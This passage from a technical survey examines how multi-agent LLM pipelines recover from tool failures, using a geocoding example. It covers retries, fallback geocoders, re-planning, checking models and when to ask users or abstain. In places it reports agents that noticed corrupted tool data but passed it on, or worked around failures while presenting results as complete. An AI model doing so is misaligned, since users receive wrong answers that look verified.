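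The agent's comparison of Brooklyn and Queens contains an error that no such trigger would catch. The database doesn't record boroughs, so the query drew a rectangle around each one. As printed, the Brooklyn rectangle also covers Wall Street and the Queens one covers East Harlem, both in Manhattan. Where the rectangles overlap, the query assigns check-ins to Brooklyn, including those in parts of Queens such as Maspeth.

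A query like this runs without an error and returns many rows, so the agent has no reason to try again. Redd and colleagues counted the answer as correct because their rules allowed approximate boundaries that didn't change the conclusion.

### Repairing code that crashes

*GeoJSON Agents* has a more formal repair loop. Its worker writes Python code for each step of a map analysis. If the code crashes, the worker reads the error message, revises the code and runs it again, up to five times. If the code still crashes, the worker reports the failure to the planner.

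In one task, the system had to find where the areas within 500 m of New York's cafés and bus stops overlap. The worker's code crashed because it used a name that didn't exist in the data. The worker corrected the code by itself and finished the task.

With GPT-4o in both roles, this version solved 68 of 70 tasks (97.1%). A version that could only choose from 40 ready-made functions solved 60 (85.7%). A task counted as solved if any of five runs succeeded. This rule is generous, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score about 97%. In practice, a user gets one answer and has no answer key for picking the best of five.

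The code-writing version failed two tasks, and in both the code ran without an error. One task was to map building density by county. A mistake in joining the map layers and calculating areas left the density field empty for every county. The worker's repair loop starts only after a crash, so it never ran, and the planner didn't catch the problem either. A simple check that the field contained at least one number would have exposed the error and triggered re-planning.

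Re-planning also failed in one case where the error was visible. The version with ready-made functions had to map population density, and its worker called an unrelated function to do the calculation. The worker reported the error and the planner changed its plan, but the system never completed the task.

On the same task, the planner in the code-writing version first asked only to see the data. The worker reported fields for land area and population, and the planner then wrote the remaining steps around them. Revising the plan after a harmless first step left less to repair later.

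It is unclear how much the repair loop adds overall, because no experiment kept the planner and removed only the loop. Removing the planner lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 58.6%, but that drop measures the value of breaking a task into steps.

### How much does re-planning add?

Dastidar, who runs the company that sells Leni, estimates that it re-planned in about 38% of tasks on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of web search and other tool use, mostly because a source had failed. Leni answered 124 of 165 questions correctly (75.2%). Dastidar corrected the company's earlier figure of 77.6% because it mixed single attempts with the best of several.

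| Configuration | Accuracy on GAIA |
|---|---|
| Underlying model with basic tools | about 60% |
| With separate planner and executors | about 70% |
| With each step sent to a suitable model | about 74% |
| With re-planning after checks | 75.2% |

According to this table, re-planning in about 63 tasks led to roughly two more correct answers. That gain is uncertain because the first three figures are internal estimates, and Dastidar had no record of how the company selected the runs behind the middle two. He also advises treating differences below about three points as unresolved, because results vary from run to run. The study therefore can't show whether re-planning helped, but it suggests that most of Leni's advantage over the bare model comes from elsewhere.

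A formula from the same paper is more useful, because it shows what the benefit depends on. Suppose a step is right with probability p before any check. The check catches a share c of the errors, and the correction fixes a share r of those it catches. The check also flags a share f of the correct results, and the correction spoils a share b of those. Afterwards, the step is right with probability:

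p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The loop helps only if the errors it fixes outnumber the correct results it spoils:

(1 − p)cr > pfb

Dastidar measured most of these quantities on 397 spreadsheet tasks, where software recalculated each file and a small model compared the values with the instructions. The check caught 8 of 40 errors (c = 0.20) and raised no false alarms on the 357 correct files. The agent repaired 6 of the 8 errors caught (r = 0.75), which raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Catching more errors would have helped more than repairing them better, because 32 errors went unnoticed and only 2 were caught but not repaired.

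For a geocoder, r is the bigger worry. Unlike the tools in RITE, a geocoder normally returns the same wrong result each time. If the new plan only repeats the request, r and b are both close to zero, and accuracy stays at p however good the check is.

Rewording the address fixes more of the flagged errors but also spoils more of the flagged results that were correct. Suppose a geocoder is right 90% of the time, the check catches half of its errors, and rewording fixes 60% of those. Rewording then adds 3 percentage points to accuracy. If the check also flags 5% of the correct results, and rewording spoils 40% of those, accuracy drops by 1.8 points. The net gain is 1.2 points, but rewording would lower accuracy overall if the check flagged more than about 8% of correct results.

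The choice of checking model also matters. In a single trial on the spreadsheet tasks, Dastidar replaced the small checking model with the large model that had edited the files, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. He suggests that a model tends to rationalize its own work. However, the small model had also been trained for checking, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference came from its independence. It would still be sensible for a pipeline to have something other than the geocoding executor decide whether the executor's result needs to be re-examined.

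### When an agent sees the problem but can't resolve it

Some agents detect an inconsistency and still end up with the wrong answer. Cho and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort 1,000 of SpatialClaw's failed runs by cause. The leading causes included mistakes in geometric reasoning, such as mishandling 3D coordinates or angles. But in what they call a "non-trivial fraction" of the failures (they don't give a percentage in the text), the agent had noticed an inconsistency, then either stuck with its flawed first idea or went back and forth between explanations without settling on one.

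These were questions about images and video, but the same thing could easily happen with an address. If one geocoder places it in Los Robles and another places it 1,222 m to the north, an agent that can call only these two will get the same two answers each time it re-plans. It may keep the first answer because it came first, or switch back and forth until it runs out of steps. More reasoning doesn't supply the missing evidence about which location is right. This fits Kraishan's finding that reasoning models changed their next action more often but didn't recover more often.

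Cho and colleagues also compared ways of acting on intermediate results. With Gemma 4 31B, average accuracy over 20 benchmarks was 59.9% when the agent could write and revise its own code after each result, 56.7% when it made one predefined tool call at a time, 55.2% when it wrote one complete program in advance, and 53.4% without tools.

Seeing intermediate results therefore added at most 1.5 points, and some of that gain may have come from the planner, which the single-program agent also lacked. Being able to run new computations in response to those results added another 3.2 points. An executor that can only repeat "geocode this address" can do little about a wrong result, even if it detects the error. If it can also run its own code, it can check whether the point lies inside the municipality or measure the distance between two candidates.

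Since an agent can go around in circles, every loop needs a limit. The systems in this section set theirs quite differently:

| System | Limit | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialAgent (Wu and colleagues) | The run ends without a usable answer | The model answers alone |
| Code-writing version of *GeoJSON Agents* | Five attempts at a piece of code | The worker reports failure to the planner |
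| Leni's spreadsheet loop (Dastidar) | Two rounds of checking | The software recalculates the file a last time and submits it |
| SpatialClaw (Cho and colleagues) | 30 steps, plus limits on consecutive failures and tool calls | The model answers from the images; if that fails, code looks for an answer in its recent messages |

At most of these limits, the agent gives an answer even if it hasn't resolved the problem. That makes sense on a benchmark, where a blank scores no better than a wrong guess. But a person looking for a pharmacy is better off being asked, "Is your house in Los Robles, or on the main road north of it?" Replying takes the user a few seconds and gives the planner information that neither geocoder had.

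## When does a fallback tool help?

When a tool returns a doubtful result, the pipeline can call the same tool again, switch to a fallback tool, ask the user (about Los Robles, for example), or report that it can't answer. The right choice depends mostly on whether repeating the call would return a different result.

| Fault | Example | Try first | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, transient | The geocoder times out | Wait and retry | Switch |
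| Loud, persistent | The provider has suspended the account | Switch | Ask or report |
| Silent, transient | A search returns half its list, once | Retry and compare | Switch |
| Silent, persistent | The geocoder always returns the house in Ponce | Switch to a tool with different data, or ask | Report |
| Coarse | The geocoder finds only the centre of Bayamón | Switch to a more precise tool, or ask | Answer for the whole city and say so |

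The last three rows apply only once a check has flagged the result. Without a check, the pipeline has no reason to do anything.

### When is a retry enough?

When a tool fails loudly, the error message often shows whether a retry could work. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies "Service Temporarily Unavailable", "Gateway Timeout" and "Too Many Requests" as transient, and "Tool Permanently Removed" and "Account Suspended" as permanent. Ordinary code can sort these messages, so the executor doesn't need a language model to decide whether to retry.

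Agents handle transient tool errors fairly well. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and made some of their tool calls fail. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 of 80 with partial responses and 75 of 80 with rate-limit errors, which occur when a client sends too many requests. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage because some agents gave up instead of retrying, but the best and worst results differ by only four runs.

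Gupta also compared plain ReAct with Reflexion, which adds written self-criticism after a failure. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 errors (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). That difference could be due to chance, and the models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) are old. The benchmark also doesn't supply substitute tools, so it measures retrying and provides little evidence about fallbacks.

Retries need a limit. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* warns that agents that keep calling a failing service add to its load. It recommends an automatic cutoff, for example after five timeouts in a row, then retrying every 30 seconds until the service is back. All agents should be able to check whether the cutoff is active. In the pharmacy pipeline, this would stop the search executor from waiting on a map service that has just failed for the geocoding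 executor.

On their own, agents often misjudge how long a fault will last. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 eventually retried 58.6% of calls that had failed at random. When the tools' functions also changed during the run, the retry rate fell to 43.6%, because a failed call could come from either a temporary fault or a lasting change.

Some agents have the opposite problem and never stop using a broken tool. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a backup search tool that always worked while the main one kept failing. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to the backup, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B didn't. One remedy is for the software to disable the main tool and tell the agent about the backup after the agent has judged five results in a row useless. A geocoding executor could use a much lower limit, since a geocoder usually returns the same answer for the same text.

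A retry can also make a silent error look more credible if it returns the same wrong value and the agent takes the agreement as confirmation. Dip and colleagues use a safeguard that re-checks a suspicious result and then warns the agent. To test it harder, they made a silent fault last for two calls instead of one, so a single retry returns the same wrong value.

### What a second geocoder adds

Suppose a main geocoder and a fallback are each right for 75% of addresses, silently wrong for 5%, and return nothing for 20%. Suppose also that their failures are independent. If the executor calls the fallback only when the main geocoder returns nothing, the results are:

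right = 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.90

wrong = 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.06

no answer = 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

For 1,000 addresses, the fallback adds 150 correct locations and 10 wrong ones. Coverage rises from 80% to 96% of addresses, and silent errors rise from 5% to 6% of addresses. The share of answers that are wrong stays at 6.25%, because the fallback is exactly as reliable as the main geocoder. A less reliable fallback would raise that share too.

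The fallback adds 15 right locations for every wrong one, so it is worth calling unless a wrong location does more than 15 times as much harm as a right one does good. It is probably worth calling for a pharmacy search. An ambulance dispatcher may prefer to hear that the address is unknown and ask the caller for a landmark.

The fallback never runs when the main geocoder returns the house in Ponce, because the result looks like a success. To catch such errors, the executor has to call both geocoders every time and compare the points they return, allowing for a small distance between two correct results.

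| Policy | Right | Wrong | User asked | No answer | Calls per address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main geocoder only | 75% | 5% | – | 20% | 1 |
| Fallback if the main one returns nothing | 90% | 6% | – | 4% | 1.2 |
| Both, accept only agreement | 56.25% | about 0% | – | 43.75% | 2 |
| Both, ask only if they disagree | 86.25% | 2% | 7.75% | 4% | 2 |

Accepting a result only when both geocoders agree nearly eliminates silent errors, because both are wrong for just 0.25% of addresses and two independent errors will seldom give the same location. But this policy leaves 43.75% of addresses unanswered. For most of those (30% of all addresses), one geocoder was right and the other found nothing.

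The last policy accepts a lone result and asks the user only when the two points differ. It cuts silent errors from 6% with the simple fallback to 2%, and about one user in 13 has to answer a question. If they all answer correctly, the pipeline gets 94% of addresses right. The remaining silent errors occur when one geocoder is wrong and the other returns nothing.

### When the two share their data

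Independence is the weak point in all of this. Two services with different names may both draw on OpenStreetMap, in which case a mistake in the map appears in both. Suppose the two geocoders return identical results for a certain share of addresses because they use the same records, and are independent for the rest:

| Addresses with shared records | Fallback if the main one returns nothing | Both, accept only agreement |
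|---|---|---|
| None | 90% right, 6% wrong | 56% right, about 0% wrong |
| Half | 82.5% right, 5.5% wrong | 66% right, 2.5% wrong |
| All | 75% right, 5% wrong | 75% right, 5% wrong |

When the two geocoders share all their records, the second adds nothing under either policy. The agreement policy is more misleading, because the pipeline accepts more answers as the overlap grows and so appears to work better. With half the records shared, 3.7% of the answers on which both geocoders agree are wrong.

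Real geocoders do fail together. Padilla found that Google, HERE and Nominatim all lacked a street address for 10.0% of the Bayamón coordinates, whereas independent failures at their individual rates would give about 2%. The counts also imply that Nominatim found an address for 89% of the coordinates where Google had succeeded, but for only 62% of those where Google had failed. A fallback gets the hard cases, so its average success rate overstates how much it will help. (These figures concern turning coordinates into addresses, and finding an address doesn't mean that it is the right one.)

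A fallback can replace a visible failure with a silent one. Padilla describes one home at the end of a private road for which Google returned no result, and another for which HERE returned the highway entrance, 1,222 m away, with its strongest label. A pipeline that calls HERE whenever Google finds nothing will send some people to the highway when it would otherwise have asked them a question.

### Do agents switch when they can?

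Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze, the benchmark on which Panthi and Abdelfattah later tried their monitor, to find out. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and sending the result. The tasks come in four levels:

- A single chain of tools with no substitutes. If a tool fails permanently, the agent should stop and report it.
- A chain in which another tool, or a short series of tools, can directly replace one step.
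- A chain in which the replacement for a series of tools is another series.
- A longer task with several such choices.

Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, one for each combination of loud or silent and transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call. The software puts the fault in whichever of the interchangeable tools the agent picks first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck, and switching always leads to a working tool.

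Nine models were tested with two prompts. The standard prompt didn't mention failures. The other included a warning that tools may fail, along with instructions to consider whether each result made sense and to stop if no tool could do a required step. The table shows average success under permanent faults for all the models except the two top scorers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

| Permanent fault | Prompt | No substitute (agent must stop) | Direct substitute |
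|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | Standard | 4% | 51% |
| Loud | With warning | 21% | 58% |
| Silent | Standard | 1% | 14% |
| Silent | With warning | 6% | 30% |

When a tool fails with a visible error and a direct substitute exists, agents do nearly as well as with no fault (59%). The substitute helps much less after a silent error, because the agent has to notice the error before it will switch.

The left-hand column shows that these models rarely stop when they should. In one published example, a model detected that a date converter kept returning corrupted data but still passed the task on to the next tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better. When it had the warning but no substitute tool, it correctly handled 60% of the loud faults and 54% of the silent ones.

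Having more alternatives didn't help. With the warning, the seven models succeeded in 58% of tasks with a loud permanent fault when there was a direct substitute, but only 25% when they had to replace one series of tools with another. Replacing a geocoder with another that returns the same fields is an example of the easier case.

The results for silent errors are probably better than map pipelines would achieve. Zhu and colleagues required every corrupted value to be detectable by common sense, such as a negative price, or Tokyo's weather for a question about Beijing. That may be why the warning doubled success in their tests, while similar instructions did little in Kraishan's trials. The house in Ponce is a somewhat similar error, but a point 1,222 m from the right house wouldn't look odd. ToolMaze's substitutes also always work, whereas real geocoders don't always work.

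*Tool-Planner* (2024), an earlier system, groups tools that have the same function. When one fails, the model must choose another from the same group, and it revises the plan only when the whole group has failed. In a multi-agent pipeline, the executor could switch between geocoders and involve the planner only if none of them works.

### Can training teach the choice?

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained a model to choose between retrying, switching and giving up. They put each training task into one of three situations. In the first, the original tool has occasional faults but still works, so retrying can succeed. In the second, the software blocks one tool for the whole run, so the agent has to use an equivalent. In the third, the software blocks every route to the answer, so the agent should stop and hand the task to a person.

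Also, 40% of calls to unblocked tools could go wrong in one of nine ways, with at most five failures per run. Six of these produced explicit errors, such as timeouts and expired logins. The other three produced no error message: missing data, outdated data, and numbers off by 10% to 25%.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first was a set of recovery notes in the prompt, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. The notes list which tool can replace which, rules such as retrying at least once, and how often earlier runs recovered from each error with each tool. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for completing them. They measured success on 402 shopping-service tasks that the model hadn't trained on.

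| | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With recovery notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| After training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| After training, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The notes helped more than the training. Five extra tools helped in every row, adding about 12 points without the notes and 5 to 7 points with them, although the last two columns also differ in how the software blocked tools.

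Most of the benefit of the notes came from their simplest part, the list of substitutes and the rules. In a separate comparison, these added 10.5 points without any statistics from earlier runs, while the statistics alone added 1.7. Panthi and Abdelfattah likewise found that naming other tools helped agents more than describing the fault. A developer can write such a list for a map pipeline in an afternoon, without any training.

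The notes did little for silent errors. They raised success by 18 to 25 points in runs with timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled responses, but by only 2.7 points with outdated data. With wrong numbers, success fell by 4.6 points, to 29.2%. The notes advise an agent on what to do after a failure, which is of little use if the agent hasn't noticed one. Adding training to the notes raised success with wrong numbers by 10.5 points.

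Two things limit how far these results apply to deployed systems. Hardly any working service fails on 40% of calls, and when Chen and colleagues lowered the rate to 5%, the combined gain from training and notes shrank from about 22 points to 9. The model was also never rewarded for stopping correctly, and the tests didn't score whether it did, so the study provides evidence about retrying and switching but not about whether training can teach a model when to give up.

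### A calculator in place of a unit converter

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a phone assistant from Alibaba, provides a neat example of a good switch. The agent had to send a user's weight in pounds to a coach. Its unit converter rejected the request twice, first with the full names of the units and then with their abbreviations. The agent then used the calculator:

70 kg × 2.20462 = 154.32 lb

It sent the result to the coach. The agent changed the wording on its second attempt, then tried something else.

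This is one published run, so we can't tell how often the agent manages such a switch. The switch also worked under unusually good conditions. The failure was obvious, the conversion factor is a fixed number that the model can supply, and the calculator is as exact as the converter. No such formula exists for finding an address, so an agent that falls back on its own memory of the coordinates when a geocoder breaks will probably put the user in the wrong place.

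### When should the pipeline ask or give up?

Asking the user works best when they have information that no tool provides, such as where the house is. It is less useful when the place service is down, because the user presumably doesn't know the pharmacies' opening hours.

If no source can supply the missing fact, the pipeline should report that. *AgentAbstain* requires that when a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no alternative, the agent report the failure or clearly mark which parts of its output it couldn't verify. An agent that works around the failure and presents the result as complete doesn't meet this requirement. When sources conflict, the agent has to tell the user about the disagreement instead of quietly choosing one. By this standard, a fuser that receives two addresses 1,222 m apart shouldn't simply use the main geocoder's address.

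The wording of the message between agents matters. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that the wording of a search tool's refusal determines whether an agent abstains. If an executor passes on an empty list, the fuser has to guess whether there are no pharmacies or the search failed. A message such as "The place service is down, so opening hours are unavailable" is much harder to misread.

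### A coarser fallback has to say so

Fallbacks are often less precise than the tools they replace, so Chen and colleagues state in their notes how detailed each substitute's data is and tell the agent to check, after switching, that the result is detailed enough for the task. For example, one of their substitutes returns a summary of all a customer's orders, while the original tool returns the details of a single order.

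Suppose the main geocoder in the pharmacy example times out, and the fallback can only look up cities. It returns the centre of Bayamón, 1.6 km from the house, with a label such as "city". If the executor passes on only the coordinates, the search runs as usual and the fuser wrongly lists D and leaves out B. The fallback has then replaced a visible error with a wrong answer that looks normal.

If the label reaches the fuser, it can work out what it is entitled to claim. Let u be the furthest that the real address could be from the returned point, and m the distance measured from that point to a pharmacy. The real distance then lies between m − u and m + u. For a 2 km limit:

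- The pharmacy is certainly close enough if m + u ≤ 2 km.
- It is certainly too far if m − u > 2 km.
- Otherwise the pipeline can't tell.

An address in Bayamón can be several kilometres from the city centre, so u is more than 2 km and no pharmacy can meet the first condition. The fuser can still list pharmacies in Bayamón that are open now, but it has to say that it couldn't locate the house and ask for a nearby landmark.

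A fallback that finds Calle 5 but not number 12 would be good enough. If no house on the street is more than 150 m from the point it returns, the search has to reach 2.15 km in each direction to include every pharmacy within 2 km of the house. Pharmacy A is at most 0.84 km from the house and B at most 1.58 km, so both are within the limit. D is at least 2.23 km away, so it is too far. The fuser can therefore give the correct answer, A and B.

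These precision checks work only if the executor can still interpret the labels after switching geocoders, and geocoders use different labels. Google's scale runs from "ROOFTOP" through "RANGE_INTERPOLATED" and "GEOMETRIC_CENTER" to "APPROXIMATE", while HERE's most precise result type is "houseNumber". A check that accepts only "ROOFTOP" will reject every result from HERE, but skipping the check for the fallback will let the pipeline accept city-centre coordinates. It is safer for the executor to translate each geocoder's labels into one scale, such as building, street and city, and store the level next to the coordinates.

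Labels are easy to lose even without a fallback. Padilla's script didn't store Google's label with the results the first time, so Padilla had to geocode the whole set with Google again.
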